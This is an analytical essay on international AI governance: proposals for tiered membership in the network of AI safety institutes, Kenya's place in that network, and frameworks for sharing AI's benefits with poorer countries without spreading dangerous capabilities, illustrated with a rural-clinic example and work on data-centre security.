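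Kenya could probably afford an AI safety institute, but finding 20 people who can test frontier models, and paying them enough to stay, may be harder. CSIS put the typical budget of an established institute at around $10 million a year, with 20 to 30 staff. CIPIT's *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan of the Kenyan National AI Strategy*, from a research centre at Adan's old university, gives the strategy's budget as $1.19 billion up to 2030. Running a typical institute for five years would take about 4% of that, if the government actually spends the money.

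The tiers' effect on participation depends on whether a country is already a member. Associate status would give Nigeria or Brazil places in working groups that they don't have now. But Kenya, the only African member, would have had no vote under the tiers. CSIS described the Network as working by consensus, or by letting members opt in, so Kenya formally had the same say as the United States. Kenya might not have lost much technical influence, since a country without testers has little effect on testing methods whatever its status. But it would have lost its say over priorities, including which languages and harms to study, even though a country can judge those without a laboratory.

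Adan and colleagues partly answer this objection. Joint funding would help poorer members take part in working groups, though it would not give them votes. Many countries could also share a regional institute, an idea Adan and colleagues credit to others. The EU's membership is a precedent, although France also has its own seat. An African institute might have a single vote on behalf of more than 50 countries.

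Promotion is the most important answer, but the proposal leaves it mostly implicit. The criteria suggest that an associate could become a core member once it had built an institute, but the proposal sets no procedure, deadline or right of appeal, and existing core members would presumably decide. The proposal would have been much fairer with a published test for promotion and a rule that founding members kept their votes while they built their institutes. Without these, it widens access to the Network's work but formalises the exclusion of poorer countries from the Network's decisions.

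### Rival designs

In a report funded by Microsoft, CSIS more openly favoured rewarding capacity. It recommended that, in the long run, members' influence be proportionate to the time, money and expertise they contributed, which would probably put the American and British institutes in charge. New members might have to show a minimum level of expertise before joining. Other countries could cooperate through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD and the G20.

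The CSIS system would be harder for poor countries to enter, and it would favour rich members even after poorer ones joined. Under the IAPS proposal, any country with an established institute gets a full vote, so Singapore's vote would count as much as America's outside the secretariat. The CSIS system does give members a reason to invest more, which equal voting doesn't. CSIS expected Kenya and Australia to contribute in more specialised ways at first, and their roles to change as their institutes matured.

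The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* compares the institutes but leaves the design of the Network to later work. It argues that the EU's AI Office is not really an AI safety institute. The office enforces the EU's AI law, has a much broader remit than the others, and had not hired a head for its safety unit more than 100 days after its launch. If the "equivalent national body" criterion were applied strictly, the EU might struggle to qualify too. Nobody proposed taking away the EU's vote, and it is fair to suspect that core members would interpret the criteria more generously for a large market than for Kenya.

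### What the Network became

The Network has not adopted tiers. In July 2026 it had the same ten members as at its launch, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya was the only member from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and China was still not a member.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a reflection of the group's evolving priorities and announces Britain as its new coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) emphasizes the removal of "safety". The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and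 Innovation. NIST, the US agency that houses the centre, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that American participation aims partly to "counter authoritarian influence". That makes a Chinese associate member very unlikely for now.

The members have done some real joint work, though its scope is narrow. In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. In their view, evaluators should set clear objectives, report their methods so that others can repeat the tests, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not yet settled what information to share. By the Seoul meeting in July, the Network had completed its first guidance document, for independent evaluators. Singapore's institute had written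 about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, and France's about what to prioritise when resources are short. Canada's had written about what evaluators should disclose, and argued for as much openness as possible except about material such as biological weapons tests and ways around a model's safeguards. The members planned to work on AI agents next.

Some of this resembles what Adan and colleagues recommended. Evaluations are now the Network's main business, and companies attend meetings without being members. But the members had agreed in Seoul to cooperate on evaluations before the commentary appeared, so the resemblance is not evidence that the commentary influenced them. Adan and colleagues also recommended a shared secretariat and a common standard for companies' safety frameworks, but one country coordinates the Network, and its joint guidance covers only how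 to run tests.

The network's unchanged membership modestly supports having tiers of membership. Equal status protected Kenya's seat, but no other developing country has joined in two years, perhaps because existing members are reluctant to add countries when every newcomer gets a full say. American politics could explain the lack of growth just as well.

Membership has also not given African countries much control over what the network works on. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that the institutes concentrate on what models can do, such as deceiving people or helping with weapons, and neglect what happens when organisations use them in places with weak institutions. Orembo, who serves on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, cites examples such as credit scores that exclude informal workers and welfare systems that allow no appeal. A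 UN scientific panel has found AI translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides, a mistake a model could make even if it passed every frontier safety test.

This is a serious challenge to the IAPS commentary, which deliberately gives the Network a narrow technical focus and leaves other subjects to other forums. The narrow focus makes sense for some of Orembo's examples, because a better test won't create a right of appeal. Kenya needs courts and regulators for that. But institutes can measure translation errors, and the Network's members now say that evaluations should cover more languages.

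Orembo says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems, and proposes a regional institute under the African Union, since few of the continent's 54 countries could run their own. The African agenda that Adan co-wrote in 2025 calls for something similar. Such an institute could test medical translations in African languages even without a vote in the Network.

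## Widening access to AI without spreading dangerous capabilities

An African testing institute would still need chips and models, and American and Chinese companies control most of the best ones. The American and Chinese governments have reasons to hold some back. A model that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen, and chips used to forecast harvests can be used for cyberattacks. Technology like this is usually called "dual-use". Much of Adan's work at Oxford is about how poorer countries could get more of it without making misuse more likely.

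Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Exporting countries then tightened their rules, even for countries that only wanted electricity.

### Voice and access

In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan and eleven co-authors, including Trager, Garfinkel and Abungu, discuss two things that most countries lack: voice, which is influence over how companies develop AI and governments regulate it, and access, which is the ability to use or build it. A country can have one without the other. Kenya has a seat in the network of safety institutes but very little computing power. Millions of Indians use ChatGPT, but their government has no formal say in how OpenAI trains it.

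The main barriers to access in the white paper are poor digital and computing infrastructure, the concentration of power in AI development, data that comes mostly from the English-speaking world, and an uneven spread of talent. These make each other worse. A model trained mainly on English text works less well in Hausa, so fewer Hausa speakers pay for it, and the developer has less reason to improve it. Engineers also tend to move to where the chips are. The dual-use problem leads frontier states to restrict access on purpose, whereas the shortage of Hausa text online is unintended.

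Adan and her co-authors consider a range of ways for a country to get AI. At one end, the country trains its own model. It can then choose the languages and safeguards, but it needs chips, electricity and specialists that few countries have. At the other end, a developer keeps the model on its own servers and users send it requests through a controlled connection. This arrangement, called structured access, lets the developer check who the users are, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Adapting an open model falls in between. In general, the options that give a country the most independence also cost the most and leave frontier states with the least control.

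The white paper describes three approaches to this conflict. The first, interest alignment, means finding arrangements that also benefit the frontier states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a GovAI report, suggests that these states could gain markets for their companies and support for the rules they favour. They could also make access conditional on following safety standards.

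ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, goes further and argues that no binding agreement on extreme risks will attract broad support unless it includes access. Its model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. Nearly every state joined that treaty, although many members without nuclear weapons have complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. AI also differs because some of the states that gave up nuclear weapons could have built them, while most countries today can't build frontier AI. Their promise not to build it is therefore worth little to the United States or China, and they would have to offer something else, such as a market, a site for data centres or help in enforcing export rules.

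The second approach, participatory architecture, covers institutions that give more countries a say in decisions. This is difficult to achieve. For example, under the tiered membership that Adan proposed a month later, many countries would have had a place in working groups but no vote.

The third is safety assurance, which means evidence or safeguards showing that wider access won't create unacceptable risk. It could include testing a model before release, checking users' identities, or inspecting a data centre. If each recipient has to prove that it can be trusted, the countries with the fewest officials and engineers will find it hardest to qualify.

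For the near term, the white paper recommends better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. These measures are sensible and would be useful whatever happens to AI. They also avoid the hardest part of the problem, because none requires a frontier state to share anything dangerous.

### The benefit-sharing framework

Adan and colleagues returned to the problem in December 2025 with the *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, which defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of, and access to, AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". By that definition, giving away a model that helps people make weapons is not benefit-sharing. The definition does not specify how much risk is acceptable or who decides.

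The framework has three pillars. The first, redistribution of economic gains, means sending some of the money made from AI to countries that would otherwise get little of it. One well-known version is the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The second, technology transfer and capacity-building, covers equipment, models and the skills to use them. The third, non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, means stopping the most harmful capabilities from spreading.

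Dennis and colleagues, by contrast, treat greater risk as one of several challenges for benefit-sharing. Making non-proliferation a pillar should reassure frontier governments, which are unlikely to share much if they think the plan ignores their security. But recipients may see it as a condition others set for them.

Adan and colleagues also outline prerequisites for readiness, meaning what a country needs before it can use what it receives. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) had already identified gaps in education, infrastructure, technical ability and regulation as obstacles to AI's spread in the Global Majority. Both later co-wrote the framework, so their list is a fair guide to what readiness involves. But donors could use such prerequisites as a reason to refuse help to countries that need it more, such as those without reliable electricity.

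Some of the mechanisms came from a workshop in Oxford in September 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) sets out four for India to pursue at its summit the following February:

- a shared public infrastructure for AI, with datasets, small efficient models and computing credits that partner countries could use
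- a review of the harms and benefits of AI already in use, led by experts from the Global Majority
- intellectual property arrangements, such as patent pools and cheaper licences for poorer countries
- coalitions of countries with the same practical need, such as cloud computing or training, whichever bloc they belong to

The public infrastructure is the most developed idea. It borrows from India's Unified Payments Interface, a public system through which banks and apps exchange payments. India's state supercomputers would host the first hub, and officials and developers from partner countries would train there. The post cites N-ATLAS, an open multilingual model from Nigeria, as a recent example of the kind of resource it calls for. State supercomputers are probably powerful enough for small models like this but are far too weak to train a frontier model.

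In the proposal, governments would also commit to open-weight models under responsible licences. This is safe enough for small models, but applying it to the most capable ones would conflict with the third pillar, because a licence that forbids designing weapons can't stop someone from using a downloaded model to design one.

The intellectual property proposal is weaker. It draws on global health, where patent pools and differential licensing made medicines cheaper. A patent has to describe the invention, so a competent factory with permission can often make the drug. Frontier AI companies rely much more on secrecy. They keep their model weights on private servers, so permission to use a patent would not give Kenya a copy. Patent pools and copyright exceptions could still help researchers who build or adapt smaller models.

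*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It recommends "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries, and takes the technology transfer provisions of the 1994 trade agreement on patents as a precedent. Those provisions require rich countries to give their companies incentives to share technology with the poorest countries, which have long complained that little reaches them. Governments can encourage companies to share AI technology, but the companies own most of it.

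The New Delhi summit's voluntary charter and applications platform are closer to the infrastructure proposal than to the workshop's other three.

### An example from health care

Suppose a country without large data centres wants to use a frontier model in 2,000 rural clinics. Nurses would ask the model about symptoms and drug doses in local languages, and the national laboratory would use it too, to study outbreaks.

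Funding under the first pillar could cover this. If each clinic sent 50 questions a day and each answer cost two cents, the bill would be about $730,000 a year. Many health ministries could afford that, and it would be a trivial expense for a large donor. Phones, electricity, internet connections and staff time would probably cost more. Money from AI profits could pay for these too, but the ministry would need a plan for when that money stopped.

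The second pillar would provide the model and the people to run it. Structured access is the quickest route because the ministry needs no data centre. It still needs engineers to connect the model to clinic records, doctors to check the model's answers, and tests in the languages patients speak. It also needs rules on who is responsible when a nurse follows bad advice.

The third pillar would require some control over how people use the model. This would hardly affect the nurses, since malaria doses are public information. It would affect the laboratory much more, because questions about how a virus spreads or resists treatment may look the same whether they come from an epidemiologist or someone planning an attack. The developer could relax its filters for named laboratory staff if the ministry verified their identities and secured their accounts. The developer might also want to keep records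 of the staff's questions, so the ministry would have to keep patients' details out of those questions.

The conflict begins if the ministry asks for the model's weights. It would have good reasons, since patient records could then stay in the country and clinics could keep working when a foreign connection failed. But anyone who obtained a copy could remove the model's safeguards with further training, and the developer could not take the copy back. Even a trustworthy ministry might have cybersecurity too poor to prevent theft of the weights.

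A compromise is to run an open model on a modest local server for routine work and use the frontier model remotely for difficult cases. Because open models are so close to the frontier, non-proliferation in this example would reduce the country's independence somewhat but make little difference to most patients' care. A country that wanted its own AI industry would lose more, because building one requires the chips, training methods and expertise that frontier states guard most closely.

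### Resources, access or profits

The GovAI report sorts benefit-sharing by what the recipient gets. Sharing resources means providing the inputs for building AI, such as chips, data and training methods. Sharing access means letting people use finished systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries. Sharing profits means passing on money, perhaps through a global fund that owns shares in AI companies.

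This division fits the health example better than the framework's pillars do. The framework puts both chips and the use of a model under technology transfer, although they carry very different risks. A clinic that can only send questions to a model cannot copy it, while someone with enough chips and the right training methods may be able to build another. But Adan and colleagues give more prominence to skills and safety, without which the ministry might have a cheap model that it couldn't use well.

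Clare, Manning and Dennis explain the trade-offs in their summary of the report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Sharing resources is the most helpful option for countries that want to develop their own AI, but it could spread dangerous technology and slow progress at the frontier. Sharing access is more practical but needs controls against misuse. Sharing money gives recipients the most freedom, but it is hard to arrange and may leave them with no part in developing AI. Clare and colleagues think a full scheme would probably need to combine these approaches.

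They also raise a more basic objection, that benefit-sharing may be unnecessary. Open models have had hundreds of millions of downloads across more than 150 countries, and the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. Our imaginary ministry could probably buy access today without any international agreement. But companies are less likely to pay for connecting a remote clinic or testing a model in a language with few paying customers. Such projects are a good use of public money and pose little security risk. Dennis and colleagues likewise suggest starting immediately with digital infrastructure and applications for development.

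Dennis, Boxi Wu and Okolo worked on both the GovAI report and the 2024 white paper, so the report is not independent support for the Oxford work. Adan is thanked in the report for her help but is not an author.

### Dependence on donors

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that benefit-sharing could leave poorer countries more dependent on the states that already dominate AI. They point out that many countries have supplied genetic material for research without getting a fair share of the resulting products, including those for pandemics. Poorer countries also remain far behind in space technology, even though the UN called for space exploration to benefit all humankind. The United States and China could use access to AI much as they have used foreign aid, to win allies and reward loyalty.

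Dennis and colleagues raise the same concern in the GovAI report. They warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to coerce weaker ones, and note that some powerful states might see this as an advantage.

The framework's best answer is capacity-building. A ministry with its own engineers, test data and computing credits can compare suppliers and switch if terms worsen. The public infrastructure proposed at the workshop would give it models that no foreign company could withdraw. Wiaterek and Snoeij, though sceptical of the history of benefit-sharing, evidently thought it was worth improving, since they went on to help write the framework.

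This answer works for small models and routine services, but much less well at the frontier, where preventing proliferation requires the kind of control over access that makes users dependent on the provider. A company that can cut off someone trying to make a pathogen can also cut off a health ministry, to protect itself or because its government orders it to, even if local staff are better trained.

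Rules about when a supplier may withdraw access would help more. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (2026), Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, including Trager, ask the G7 group of rich democracies to create enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. A good guarantee might let a company suspend a suspicious account at once but require notice and an appeal before it cuts off a whole country's clinics. Enforcement would be difficult, because the United States would have to accept limits on its own power and China is not in the G7.

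Wiaterek and Snoeij preferred to start with bargaining power. They suggested that India, OpenAI's second-largest market at the time, could demand better terms for itself and other countries. Small countries have no comparable market to offer. India might be able to bargain for others, but it also competes for investment and may prefer to use its influence for its own companies.

Competition between the two leading states may give smaller countries another kind of leverage, because a country with two suppliers can ask each for a better offer. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. The newspaper presents a statement by G20 ministers that September as the start of an American response, although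 China's representatives also agreed to it. Smaller countries may also come under pressure to choose one supplier, as Wiaterek and Snoeij feared.

### Data-centre security

Adan's later work considers under what conditions a frontier state might let powerful technology leave its territory. In January 2025, representing the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she gave a seminar called *The Political Economy of Strategic Technology Transfer*. The topic was timely because earlier that month the Biden administration had announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, with exemptions for close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it. Adan's talk has no published text, so it is unclear what she argued.

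Adan's seminar for the Foresight Institute was about AI data centres. Its abstract describes a growing gap between the places where people use advanced AI and the places equipped to manage its risks. Her research compares data centre security in the United States, where the industry is well established, with security in the United Arab Emirates, a newer hub. She wants to find out what technical and institutional safeguards each country has, what is missing, and what prevents newer hubs from adopting better protection. Her doctorate is on a similar topic.

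Model weights stolen in Abu Dhabi are as useful to a thief as weights stolen in Virginia. If both sites were equally well protected, and outsiders could verify it, an American company would have less reason to keep its best models at home. Better security could therefore ease the conflict between technology transfer and non-proliferation, at least for the risk of theft. It would do less to stop a host government from misusing the technology.

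The abstract's figures include $500 billion for Stargate, the American data-centre project, and $85 billion from Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2025. These are mostly plans to build and equip data centres, and the abstract does not separate out the money for protecting them. The figures show how much there is to protect, but not that spending on security is concentrated in a few countries.

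The comparison remains a research question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists the group's publications in this field up to July 2026, and none of them reports results from the comparison.

The Emirates are a sensible choice for studying new hubs because they are building on a huge scale and need American approval for the best chips, but they are a poor guide to what most of the Global South could afford. A government that struggles to keep its clinics powered is unlikely to pay for a highly secure data centre, and might rent space in Abu Dhabi instead. Its health service would then depend on the Emirates as well as the United States.
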